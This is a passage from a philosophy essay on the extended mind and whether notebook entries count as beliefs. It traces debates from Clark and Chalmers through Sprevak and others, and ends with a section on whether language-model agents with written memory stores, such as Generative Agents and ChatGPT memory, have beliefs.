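Another difference is that a page keeps whatever its owner wrote on it, whereas what a person recalls depends partly on her mood and goals at the time, and on what she has learned since the event. Psychologists call such memory *reconstructive*, because recalling something involves rebuilding it as well as finding it. The philosopher Terry Dartnall objected that Otto's case seems plausible only to people who have an outdated picture of memory as a storeroom. If surgeons put a chip containing a treatise on nuclear physics in someone's head, he said, she wouldn't know any nuclear physics as a result. The text might even be in a language she couldn't read.

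Clark accepts the psychology. He even allows that memory may be so active that it is hard to tell where remembering stops and reasoning begins. But he points out that people also learn things by rote. Someone who has memorized a poem may have to start from the first line to get to the sixth, and she can memorize a Latin text without understanding a word of it. This is unlike most remembering, yet people usually count it as a kind of knowledge. Cognitive scientists also thought for many years that all human memory consisted of stored symbols that stayed the same until retrieved. They may have been wrong, but nobody at the time thought their theory implied that humans had no minds.

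He also considers witnesses to a car accident. An experimenter can lead an ordinary witness to misremember the colour of a car, but can't mislead Otto this way if he has written the colour in his notebook. The ordinary witness may then say "blue" where Otto says "red", but what each retrieves guides his answers and further beliefs in the same way.

Clark's best point is the historical one. If memory had turned out to store information unchanged, people would still have believed and remembered things, so reconstruction can't be part of what those words mean. The example of rote learning is less helpful. Someone who can recite a Latin text without understanding it knows which words come next, but she doesn't believe its claims. Similarly, if the person with the chip can't understand the treatise, it won't affect what she thinks about reactors, so by Clark's own standard she has no beliefs about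 them. Otto's case is different because he understands what he wrote. The chip is therefore a problem for the view that storing text is enough for belief, but Clark doesn't hold that view.

### The museum that is no longer there

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, accepts much of what Clark says but denies that the entries in Otto's notebook are beliefs. He argues that beliefs normally change when related beliefs change, and notebook entries don't. He calls this feature of belief *informational integration*. His objection doesn't require a notebook to show any of the effects that psychologists find in the laboratory.

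For example, someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will usually believe that they live at the same address. If she hears that they have divorced, she will probably stop believing that they share an address, normally without deliberately revising her opinions. Weiskopf argues that a state that doesn't update automatically in this way isn't a belief. Farkas later used the same feature to distinguish Otto's role from Inga's.

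He imagines a man called Waldo, whose memory is unreliable but better than Otto's. Waldo writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later he hears that the museum has gone to make way for a bypass, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also remembered that the museum's café made good coffee, he would now think of the café in the past tense. But the sentence about 53rd Street stays unchanged in his notebook.

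Otto is worse off. Page 10 of his notebook gives the museum's address, and page 20 records its demolition. If both entries are beliefs, Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists. The conflict would be easy to notice if the two entries were side by side. Weiskopf adds that the problem grows with the size of the store. A larger notebook is more useful, but its owner is less likely to remember what she has already put in it. Files on a laptop have the same problem, and nothing about a computer's memory store automatically prevents it.

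Some updating belongs to the coarse role itself, though Clark could say that it is one more detail of how human memory happens to work. We can test that reply by taking a feature away and seeing which everyday predictions fail. If Inga's memory showed no primacy effect, her friends would never notice, and she would still do everything they expected of her on the basis of her beliefs. But if her beliefs stopped responding to news, a friend who told her that the museum was gone would expect her to change her plans for the afternoon, and she would set off for 53rd Street anyway. People rely on this kind of expectation whenever they tell each other anything. As Weiskopf says, it isn't clear what to predict about someone who believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it has been demolished.

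Weiskopf thinks that two creatures could use different procedures to keep their beliefs up to date, and that common sense doesn't specify which procedure is right. The updating needn't even be automatic. If Otto went through his notebook whenever he learned something and crossed out whatever was no longer true, his entries could qualify as beliefs. Weiskopf objects that hardly anyone does this. His objection isn't about where the memory is located. He describes Wanda, who has an electronic memory outside her body that is connected directly to her brain and updates along with the rest of her memory, and he thinks its contents would be much better candidates for beliefs than Otto's entries.

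For Weiskopf, the role requires only that beliefs *typically* change in response to information the person herself considers relevant. This allows for people who are stubborn and for the conflicting beliefs that everyone has. A fanatic who thinks nothing could count against his opinion therefore still believes it.

Clark's account can deal with Waldo better than Weiskopf suggests. Clark admits that an entry doesn't change while it is in the notebook, but he says that what matters is its effect when its owner uses it. If Waldo opens his notebook and reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, he will remember the demolition and stay at home. Since he would no longer accept the entry on reading it, it is no longer ready to guide his actions. One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions therefore implies that he has stopped believing it, even though the entry is unchanged.

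This doesn't work for Otto. He has forgotten page 20, so when he reads page 10 he accepts the address and walks to a building site. His entry meets every condition Clark and Chalmers listed, but it doesn't do what a belief would do. If he kept everything about the museum on one page, he would see both entries together and stay at home. Whether his entries behave like beliefs therefore depends on how he organizes his notebook, which the four conditions don't mention. A defender of the coarse role would probably do best to add updating to the list and accept that the original Otto, as Weiskopf says, may not qualify.

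### Who decides which differences matter

The test above uses everyday predictions as its standard. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, rejects this standard, although he agrees with Clark that minds can extend beyond the head. He also agrees that the parity principle doesn't require outside processes to match the human brain in detail, but applying the principle still requires some basis for judging which processes are cognitive. Some differences must matter, since a mechanism that couldn't store and retrieve information in ways that suit the context wouldn't be memory, wherever it was.

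Wheeler wants scientists and philosophers to develop a theory of what makes something part of a cognitive system. The theory must not mention location. They could then apply it to brains, bodies and notebooks to see which qualify. So he accepts Adams and Aizawa's demand for a mark of the cognitive but disagrees with them about what the mark is. He doesn't say in this paper what the theory would contain.

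He distrusts everyday judgment mainly because most people assume the mind is inside the body. People may be happy to say that an architect intended details of a building that are settled in her drawings but were never in her head. But if a protester stole the plans for Terminal 5 at Heathrow, nobody would think that part of the architect Richard Rogers's mind was missing. Rupert makes a similar point about memory. He thinks "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach" sounds wrong to anyone who understands it, whereas Otto can see his notebook whenever he likes.

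In *Finding the Mind* (2010), Clark replies that a scientific theory would be biased from the start, because scientists would have to begin with clear examples of cognitive processes, and all of those would be in brains. He considers the theory that the brain's basic activity is predicting its own sensory input and correcting its errors. Even if this turned out to be true of all thinking, the theory would describe circuits that humans share with much less intelligent animals, and it wouldn't settle whether a person who writes notes to reduce her errors is thinking partly on paper. Scientists could call only the neural part cognitive or include the notes, and Clark has come to doubt that any simple experiment could decide between these options.

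This is the difficulty Block had raised about universal psychology, where the laws psychologists found would depend on which creatures they studied first. It also shows that neutrality about location doesn't determine how detailed memory's functional role should be. A theory that defined memory by negative transfer and the generation effect would be neutral about location, because a notebook that showed these effects would count as memory. But it would still exclude Block's Martians if their memories worked differently. Wheeler's theory would therefore need a reason other than neutrality about location for leaving such effects out.

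Clark prefers to rely on everyday patterns of explanation. He says that treating Otto's entries as beliefs lets people find many of the same patterns in what Otto does and would do as in ordinary believers, despite differences such as recency and primacy effects. Wheeler's examples don't fully undermine this, because people may be wrong about where memories are and still predict well what someone who remembers an address will do. But if everyday explanation is the standard, Clark can't choose only the parts of it that fit Otto. People also expect someone who remembers an address to know it without looking it up, and to stop relying on it when they hear that the museum has closed for good.

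### How coarse is too coarse?

Clark doesn't say how coarse the similarity between Otto and Inga may become before the notebook entries stop being beliefs. He thinks that people already grasp the relevant pattern but that probably nobody could put it into words, which makes it hard to tell when the similarity has become too coarse. Otto has to read his entries, his memory doesn't reconstruct anything, and his entries don't correct one another. Clark can dismiss each of these differences as a detail, but enough of them together would leave very little of the belief role.

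Some external aids clearly don't play even the coarse role of a belief. Suppose that, instead of giving Otto a notebook, someone paints arrows on the pavement from his house to the museum. The arrows reliably get him there, and he follows them without question. But they don't help him tell a tourist the address, choose a bus or realize that a parade on 53rd Street will be in his way. They affect one action and combine with almost nothing else he thinks. Clark agrees that arrows painted along a country walk aren't plausibly part of anyone's thinking, but he suspects this is because they don't belong to a particular person in the right way. A simpler reason, based on the coarse role, is that a belief has to be available for many purposes.

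Otto's notebook is somewhere between the arrows and Inga's memory. In his foreword to *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers suggests that there may be no single correct place to draw the line, because it depends on what people want to explain. It is natural to explain why Otto walked north by saying that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street, but to explain why he reached for his notebook by saying that he didn't know where the museum was. Chalmers thinks ordinary knowledge can be like this too. If a child hesitates before saying that 7 times 8 is 56, we can explain the pause by saying that she didn't know the answer and had to think, and still explain her full marks in the test by saying that she knew her tables.

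Chalmers considers it largely a matter of terminology whether Otto's entry is called a "belief", as long as the entry explains Otto's actions much as a belief would. Whether it does depends on how the notebook works in practice. If Otto regularly corrects his entries, his friends can predict what he will do by treating them as his beliefs. If he never does, they will do better to remember what is on each page and guess which page he will open.

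## Do coarse roles admit too many beliefs? 2009 to 2020

Clark defended Otto's notebook by imagining Martians whose memories work differently from ours. In 2009 Mark Sprevak argued that if the role of belief is coarse enough to include these Martians, it also includes records that nobody has read, so people would believe things they have never heard of. Block had objected in 1978 that coarse roles attribute minds to systems that lack them. Sprevak added that they also attribute absurd beliefs to people, and he took this as a reason to reject functionalism.

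### From ink marks to an unused program

Functionalists usually want to allow that a creature made of very different materials could have the same kinds of mental states as we do. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, calls this the *Martian intuition*. It limits how detailed a role can be. For example, if the role of pain specified exactly how quickly pain fades, a Martian whose pain faded slightly faster than ours would not be in pain. Sprevak's argument goes from this intuition to Otto as follows:

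1. A Martian with an unfamiliar kind of memory could still have beliefs, so functional roles must be coarse enough to include him.
2. One such Martian stores information as ink marks inside his head and makes new marks when he learns something. These marks are standing beliefs.
3. At this grain, Otto's notebook entries do for Otto what the ink marks do for the Martian.
4. By the parity principle, it makes no difference that the entries are outside Otto's head.
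5. Otto's entries are therefore beliefs.

Most critics of the extended mind already accept that a mind *could* extend beyond the head. Sprevak argues for a stronger conclusion. Because real people use notebooks, anyone who accepts the imaginary Martian case has to accept that minds like Otto's extend in the actual world.

Clark might welcome this conclusion, but the argument also works with stranger Martians. Sprevak thinks we would still call a Martian's memory a memory if it worked like a library, an address book or the internet. If so, people who use these things should have the corresponding mental states. According to Akagi (2009), anyone in a library would then believe whatever is written in its books, and anyone with a graphing calculator would know integral calculus.

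In Sprevak's most extreme example, his office computer contains a program that works out the dates of the Mayan calendar for the next 5,000 years. He doesn't know the program is there, and he has never run it or wondered about the Mayan calendar, but he could quickly find it and get an answer if he wanted one. Sprevak compares this case to that of a Martian whose brain contains the same algorithm as an accidental by-product of his genes, and who has never used or noticed it. If the algorithm is one of the Martian's mental processes, then the program is one of Sprevak's.

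A more ordinary case has the same structure. Ruth downloaded an encyclopedia to her phone and has never opened it. She has never learned that the Loire is the longest river in France, but she could find this in the encyclopedia within seconds and would believe it. A Martian could be born with the same text in his brain and never have used it either. If he believes that the Loire is France's longest river, Sprevak's argument implies that Ruth does too.

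*The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), a blog post, objects that the Martian's calendar algorithm would never evolve, because it would probably never be of any use to its owner. The post accepts that this doesn't refute Sprevak. An imaginary case is enough to test a definition, as with Block's lookup machine.

### Conditions for belief or conditions for thinking

Clark and Chalmers seem to have an easy way to exclude Ruth's encyclopedia, because it fails two of the four conditions that Otto's notebook meets. Ruth can get at it easily and would trust it, but she doesn't habitually consult it and has never accepted what it says.

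Sprevak replies that these conditions break the parity principle, because they demand more of outside resources than of processes in the head. Drayson lists Sprevak's examples of processes that are part of the mind but each fail one of the conditions. People seldom draw on the abilities behind their most creative work. The visual system uses information about eye position that the person can't directly access. And people don't automatically accept whatever they imagine or desire.

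Drayson answers that Sprevak has misread the conditions. Clark and Chalmers were describing features of standing beliefs, not saying what makes any process cognitive, so facts about imagination and eye position are irrelevant. On her reading, a candidate for belief must have the features that distinguish standing beliefs. Ruth's article lacks them because, if asked about French rivers, Ruth would say she didn't know, without thinking of her phone.

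Akagi raises a related complaint that Sprevak confuses the claim that cognitive processes extend beyond the head with the claim that mental states such as beliefs do. For example, a graphing calculator might carry out part of a student's calculation without giving her any knowledge of calculus.

Drayson's reply deals with Sprevak's human examples but not with his Martians, some of whom do have unusual beliefs. Wadham describes several in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, including one that quickly checks whether each thing it remembers is plausible before accepting it, and another that has great difficulty accessing its memories. Both still seem to have beliefs, so neither automatic acceptance nor easy access is necessary for belief. If none of the conditions is necessary, failing one or two of them doesn't show that Ruth lacks the belief. Drayson also concedes that her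 approach needs a separate list of conditions for every other kind of mental state.

### Features that count together

Sprevak blames functionalism for the absurd results, and suggests that perhaps nobody can say in general what makes a system mental. Wadham blames a method that Sprevak shares with Clark. When a critic points out a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark imagines a Martian who differs from us in that respect but still has beliefs, and concludes that the difference doesn't matter. Sprevak uses the same method to get from Otto to cases like Ruth's. Both assume that a feature matters only if nothing could be a belief without it.

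Wadham shows what is wrong with this by claiming that a drumstick is a pen. If someone objects that it can't write, he replies that a pen without ink can't either. If someone objects that it doesn't look like a pen, he describes a pen that doesn't look like one. He could answer every objection this way, but the drumstick still wouldn't be a pen, because it lacks too many features of pens at once.

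Jackson and Braddon-Mitchell, whose version of functionalism Clark relies on, compare mental states to pens. Pens typically contain ink, fit in the hand, have a nib, and so on, but a pen can lack any of these features if it has enough of the others. Similarly, Lewis requires a system to satisfy only most of the platitudes about a mental state. He also imagined a determined deceiver who always behaves as if his mental states were different from what they are. The deceiver's beliefs don't guide his actions in the usual way, but they are still beliefs because they are normal in other respects.

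On this view, a candidate must have enough of the typical features of belief, but no single feature is required. Wadham's examples are guiding action, responding to evidence, not being under voluntary control, and having characteristic causes and effects. Ruth's article fits none of them well. It has never influenced her actions, no evidence she comes across will change it, and she would have to choose to look at it. Common-sense functionalists can therefore deny that she has the belief without finding a feature that every belief must have.

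The same reasoning makes Otto's case less clear, because he differs from Inga in several ways. Wadham leaves open whether Otto has the belief, and concludes only that no one has shown that common-sense functionalism implies that he does.

Clark could reply that only his critics treated single features as necessary, and that he was just refuting them. He could then say that Ruth's encyclopedia fails too many of his own conditions. Wadham answers that if Clark can exclude Ruth this way, his critics can change their argument too and exclude Otto by claiming that he fails too many of theirs.

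The problem with the relaxed rule is that its result depends on how people count differences. Otto does worse if needing eyes, needing light and needing to turn pages count as three differences than if they count as one, "having to read". So the rule needs weights for the features as well as a list of them, and Wadham doesn't provide weights. One could give more weight to features that matter to everyday predictions, as updating does.

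Clark could also try to put all Otto's peculiarities into one Martian. This Martian would look at his ink marks with an inner eye, turn over sheets of them to find the right one, and cross out old marks by hand. He would differ from Otto only in where the marks are. But each addition makes it less obvious that he remembers what is on the sheets, which is what we would expect on Wadham's view.

### Whether everything in a Martian's head is mental

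Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, accepts extended minds but rejects Sprevak's use of the Martians. As Drayson explains Wheeler's reply, Sprevak needs a much stronger claim than the Martian intuition, namely that *any* process in a physically different creature's head is part of its thinking. This isn't true even of human beings, whose brains also regulate breathing and digestion. Akagi similarly remarks that a stone wouldn't become part of someone's thinking just by being in his head.

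A calendar algorithm seems more like thinking than digestion does, but Drayson says this depends on how well the algorithm is integrated with the rest of the Martian's mind. If it is well integrated, it differs from the isolated program on Sprevak's computer, so the parity principle doesn't apply. If the program were equally well integrated with its owner's thinking, it would no longer be absurd to call it part of his mind.

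The Martian with the encyclopedia can also be described in two ways. In the first, when a friend suggests a boat trip on the longest river in France, he at once thinks of the Loire and wonders whether they could stay with his cousin in Nantes. He plainly believes that the Loire is the longest river in France, but he isn't like Ruth, who would have no idea where they were going. In the second, nothing comes to mind, and he could learn the answer only by deciding to search the text in his brain. He is then like Ruth, but it isn't obvious that he believes anything about the Loire. Sprevak's argument requires a Martian who clearly has the belief and is functionally like Ruth, but neither description meets both conditions.

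This is the most effective reply to the unread encyclopedia, because it lets functionalists keep both the Martians and the parity principle. It requires a candidate's stored information to be integrated with the rest of its thinking, but doesn't specify how closely. Wheeler would have to get that answer from the theory of the cognitive he hopes for. Without such a theory, functionalists can reject clear cases like Ruth's but have no principled way to decide about Otto, who uses his notebook constantly but still has to look things up in it.

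### Whose belief is it?

Miyazono (2016), in *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?*, objects to a different step. He argues that the functionalist argument shows at most that the combined system of Otto and his notebook believes the museum is on 53rd Street, not that Otto himself does. Miyazono compares his objection to a well-known reply to John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Some critics replied that the whole system, including Searle and the instructions, might understand Chinese even if he didn't.

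He thinks this also answers Sprevak. If anything believes that the Loire is France's longest river, it is the system made up of Ruth and her phone, not Ruth herself, who is as ignorant of this as she seems.

According to Milojevic (2018), in *Extended mind, functionalism and personal identity*, Miyazono charges that Clark and Chalmers identify the original subject with the combined one without justification. They did identify the two in 1998, when they proposed treating Otto himself as an extended system made up of his body and the outside resources he relies on. If they are right, a belief of the combined system is one of Otto's beliefs.

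Diva, whose circuit restored her ability to do division, is naturally described as having gained a new part. Nobody would say that she still can't divide and that only the combination of her and the circuit can. Miyazono therefore needs a reason for treating Otto differently. An obvious candidate is how closely the parts work together, since the circuit is connected directly to Diva's brain, while Otto has to find and read his notes. But someone who gives this reason relies on integration again, not just on the difference between a person and a larger system.

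Miyazono's reply also keeps most of the surplus beliefs but attributes them to different subjects. If Ruth and her phone together believe everything in the encyclopedia, every visitor to a library is part of another system that believes everything in its books. This may be less absurd than saying that the visitors themselves believe it all, but it adds a great many believers. To avoid this, one would need to say which combinations of people and objects can have beliefs. Miyazono's reply thus requires anyone who ascribes a belief to say which system has it, and to show that the stored information plays the belief role for that system rather than a larger or smaller one.

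### One grain for thinkers and another for beliefs

Some functionalists can reject Sprevak's starting point. Drayson notes that psychofunctionalists have little reason to care about Martians. She thinks his argument works, if at all, only against those who use common sense to define the role of belief. But psychofunctionalists still face Block's charge of chauvinism.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* (2020) separates what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular kind of state, such as a human belief. Human belief might by definition be connected with consciousness or deliberate judgment. Martians might lack these connections and still have psychological states, because their states would be connected with one another in a Martian way. A notebook entry may have neither the connections that human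 beliefs have with other human states nor any connections with Martian states. If so, a theory can count the Martians' states as psychological without counting the notebook entry as one.

On this view, a belief must belong to a set of psychological states that interact with one another, and a human belief must also have the particular connections that define belief. Ruth's article meets neither requirement, because it has no effect on what she infers, doubts or wants, and it isn't part of a Martian's psychology either. Otto's entries are a harder case because they have at least some connections with his other states. He wrote them after judging them to be true, and he uses them with his desires to decide where to go.

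On this theory, a Martian's states might not be beliefs in the human sense, which is a milder drawback than the chauvinism Block objected to. The theory also needs an account of when a set of interacting states is psychological. If that account is too coarse, the states of Bolivia's economy might count as psychological.

The 2020 distinction suggests a more general one, between how much a whole system must resemble us to count as a thinker and how much one of its states must resemble our beliefs to count as a belief. A functionalist can set a coarse standard for thinkers and a finer one for beliefs, and so accept that a Martian thinks without accepting that every record in his head is a belief.

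This helps to explain why Sprevak's examples differ in strength. The ink-mark Martian keeps *all* his memories as ink marks. If none of them were beliefs, he would have no standing beliefs, which is hard to accept of someone who talks and plans as we do. The Martian with the calendar algorithm presumably has thousands of ordinary beliefs, so he would remain a thinker even if the algorithm did nothing. We can be sure he has a mind without being sure the algorithm is part of it. The same is true of Ruth, and of Otto, whose other beliefs make him a thinker whether or not his notebook is part of his mind.

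Setting a separate standard for beliefs doesn't settle how fine that standard should be. Suppose Ruth downloaded the encyclopedia only this morning. She knows her general knowledge is poor, and has firmly resolved to consult the encyclopedia before she acts on any factual question. No such question has come up yet, so she hasn't opened it. She is now disposed to use it constantly, can reach it easily, and will accept whatever she reads in it. If constant use is a matter of dispositions, the encyclopedia meets all three conditions that Clark kept. He would have to say that she already believes everything in it, including that the Loire is the longest river in France, when it is much more natural to say that she is ready to *form* these beliefs.

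A coarse role with only these three conditions therefore admits too many beliefs. Restoring the condition of past endorsement would exclude Ruth's articles and keep Otto's entries, but it would make belief depend on history again. Requiring stored information to interact with the rest of what a person thinks, even when she isn't looking it up, would exclude Ruth's articles without relying on history. But it would probably also exclude Otto's address, for the reason Weiskopf gave.

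## AI agents that keep written memories, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, developers have built language-model agents that depend on written notes even more than Otto does. Otto can follow a conversation without his notebook, but a language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one *call* (a single request for a response) to the next. If an agent comes across something on Monday, it can use it on Tuesday only if software has kept a note of it.

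### How a generative agent selects its notes

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, each of which relies on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. When a character comes across something, a program adds a timestamped sentence about it, such as "The refrigerator is empty", to that character's *memory stream*.

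The stream soon grows too long for the context. When a character has to act, the program therefore scores every note and gives the model the highest-scoring ones that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where *h* is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the note, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new note, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking out a crush. Relevance is how close the note is in meaning to the current situation, which software measures by turning each into a vector (a list of numbers) and comparing the vectors' directions. The program then rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows a different weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

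Suppose an agent has an old note that a museum is on 53rd Street and a newer one that it has moved to 60th Street for the summer. The agent wrote the newer note 200 hours ago and hasn't retrieved it since, but it retrieved the old note ten hours ago while answering a question about buildings on 53rd Street. Now a user wants to visit the museum. Assume that across the whole stream, recency scores run from almost 0 to 1, importance scores from 1 to 10, and relevance scores from 0.20 to 0.80.

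| | "The museum is on 53rd Street" | "The museum has moved to 60th Street" |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.995¹⁰ = 0.95 | 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37 |
| Importance | 2, rescaled to 0.11 | 5, rescaled to 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.74, rescaled to 0.90 | 0.80, rescaled to 1.00 |
| **Score** | **1.96** | **1.81** |

The outdated note scores higher, although the correction is more important and more relevant. If the context has room for both, the model can compare them and work out which is current. If it has room for only one, the agent will send the user to 53rd Street. The correction would have ranked first if the agent had written it less than about 131 hours ago. The formula doesn't lower a note's score when another note contradicts it, so this agent can make the same mistake as Weiskopf's Otto, who reads page 10 and has forgotten page 20.

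Smallville's characters sometimes combine their notes without being asked anything. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest notes and asks for three questions that could be answered from them. The program then retrieves notes relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions and cites the notes that support them. The program adds these conclusions, which Park and colleagues call *reflections*, to the stream. Before the program had this step, a character called Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, and he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Once he had reflections about his own research and Maria's, he chose Maria.

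Ruth's unread encyclopedia never interacts with anything else she thinks. Reflection lets an agent's notes interact to some extent, but the program only adds new notes and doesn't correct the ones it started from.

Park and colleagues also gave a character called Isabella the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited people over two days, some of them passed the news on, and five characters came to the café at the right time. The characters' most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant note and embellishing one. Park and colleagues say that verbs like "invite" are shorthand, and that their characters, like Disney characters, only seem to be agents.

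According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of agent memory, most systems that retrieve notes still use this scoring scheme.

### Memory functions in 2026

Developers now let the model manage some of its own memory files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a function that gives Claude, the company's language model, a folder of text files. Claude can send requests to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the developer's application carries them out. When the function is on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context might be reset at any moment. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic suggests keeping a progress log that Claude reads at the start of each session and updates before the end.

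Anthropic reports that adding this function and *context editing*, which removes old material from the context, improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 39%. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the gain didn't depend on notes.

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older kind is a list of separate items, which ChatGPT saves when users ask it to or when the items seem useful. The newer kind is a broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

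OpenAI wants this memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. It illustrates the last aim with a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Over the same period, "long-term accuracy", which is probably the measure of staying current, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

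Weiskopf found that Otto's notebook does not stay current, because hardly anyone keeps revising old entries. Software can revise its entries continually. A summary revised after each conversation therefore has a better claim to be a set of beliefs than Otto's notebook has, although OpenAI's figures suggest that the revision still often fails. Copies are a further problem, because if a user deletes a chat that mentions an old address, the address can remain in a memory that ChatGPT saved from that chat.

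### The argument that such agents have beliefs

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that agents like Smallville's have beliefs and desires on nearly all the theories of belief they consider. They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex and treat the stored files as part of the agent. They propose that an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence with that content, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence such as "You desire that the party goes well".

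| Theory | What belief requires | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and reason as if something were true | The agents have beliefs |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same dispositions, plus dispositions to have certain experiences | Borderline believers, if they have no experiences |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as the rational result of the belief | The agents have beliefs |
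| Representationalism | A stored representation that has content, affects behaviour and largely fits everyday generalizations about belief | The agents have beliefs |
| Lewis's functionalism | A state that fits the platitudes about belief | The agents have beliefs |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that human psychology gives to belief | Perhaps not |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Isabella's party. If she didn't have the goal of holding a party, it would be hard to explain why she has so many conversations about the same evening. The stored sentence also helps cause her behavior, and English sentences have content, so they conclude that the agents meet the representationalist's requirements too. Philosophers have long argued over whether people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents do think in one, which is English.

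They also point out that, under functionalism, whether the agents have beliefs depends on how the role is specified. Narrow dispositionalism is itself a functionalist theory, one that defines the role entirely by dispositions to act and reason. A psychofunctionalist may refuse to ascribe beliefs to a system built so differently from a person. The entries in the table therefore differ partly in how detailed a role they require, and the agents do well on the less detailed ones.

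Smallville's notes are a simple example of what a psychofunctionalist could object to. A note's recency score halves every 138 hours, however old the note is, whereas much of the data on human forgetting fits Rupert's power law, in which each halving takes longer than the last. A note also stays in the stream word for word after its score has fallen almost to zero.

The argument also has weaknesses when the functional role is described coarsely. Storing a sentence in the memory stream can't be enough for belief, because a note that never scores highly enough to reach the model has no more effect than a sentence locked inside a robot. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could easily add that the program must be disposed to retrieve the sentence when it matters. A representationalist who follows Adams and Aizawa will object that the sentences mean something only because English speakers use them that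 way. Block's warning about imitation also applies to Isabella's behaviour, since the model was trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of people planning parties.

That last objection is weaker than it seems, because human writing may explain why Isabella behaves like a typical host, but not why people came to this café at five o'clock on this date, details that were in the notes. The example is good evidence that stored sentences guided a long series of actions, but much weaker evidence that anything with a mind performed them.

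### Otto's four conditions

**Constant use.** Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would help. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes "Digital Andy", a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy from a store of 58 of his publications. Whenever a user types a question, a program finds the 20 closest paragraphs, or the 5 closest sections, and gives them to the model with the question. ChatGPT searches only when stored information is likely to improve its response. Both systems meet the constant-use condition, because it covers only occasions when the notes would be relevant.

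**Easy access.** Stored text is useless if the software can't find it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, tested searches of 8,030 short texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. A language model wrote a question about each of 1,103 texts, and the researchers counted how often a search ranked the right text first. Searching by factual content succeeded for 71.6% of the questions, and adding emotional similarity raised this only to 72.2%.

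The search therefore returned the wrong text more than a quarter of the time. This probably overstates the failure rate for real agents, which usually read several notes at once and so may still see the right one if it ranks second or third. However, the language model wrote each question from the text it was about, so the questions were easier to match to the right text than real users' questions would be.

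Access also depends on how engineers divide up the text. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when its store held separate paragraphs, but not when it held whole sections, because the search then missed the passage that mentioned her. If notes are beliefs, whether the system had a belief about Lolo depended on how someone had divided a book, so nobody can list a system's beliefs just by reading its files. Clark and Chalmers likewise made the belief of Inga's friend Lucy depend on whether she could retrieve it, which makes this result less odd.

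Otto automatically endorses what he reads in his notebook. A model could read a note and ignore it, because it may already have an answer in its weights. Smart and colleagues call this overlap between notes and weights the redundancy problem. They imagine an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up anyway. They see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's if she acts on what she reads. But if she still relies on her memory, the page plays no part in her belief.

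They put 20 questions to the same model under four conditions: with retrieved paragraphs, with retrieved sections, with no retrieval, and with no retrieval but an instruction to answer as Andy Clark. When asked who Otto was, the model with neither retrieval nor the instruction explained that Otto is a Germanic name. With only the instruction, it identified him as the man with the notebook, so that information was already in its weights. Retrieval still made a difference when the model was asked about the "Dark Room Problem", which it connected with Clark's work on prediction when it had the retrieved sections but not when it had only the instruction.

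This test was informal. The researchers collected one response to each question and judged the results themselves. It shows that notes can add to what is in a model's weights, but not which the model follows when the two conflict. One could test this by taking a model whose training text nearly always puts the museum on 53rd Street, giving it a note that the museum has moved to 60th, and seeing where it sends the taxi.

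Preferences come closer to a conflict, because a vegetarian who asks for a restaurant may need a different answer from the one ChatGPT would give most people. In the OpenAI tests that Windows Report describes, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The figures don't separate failures to find a preference from failures to act on it.

Complete trust in stored notes wouldn't be desirable, because outsiders can alter them, as Sterelny said of notebooks. Developers therefore have a good reason to make models check their notes. But a model that checked every note before using it would fail Clark and Chalmers's condition that stored information be endorsed automatically.

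**Past endorsement.** Otto wrote down the address because he had accepted it. Researchers, by contrast, loaded nearly a million words into Digital Andy's database without the model assessing any of them. The same is largely true of the messages in a connected Gmail account. If belief doesn't require past endorsement, ChatGPT may believe whatever the user's relatives have written in their emails, as Ruth would believe everything in her encyclopedia.

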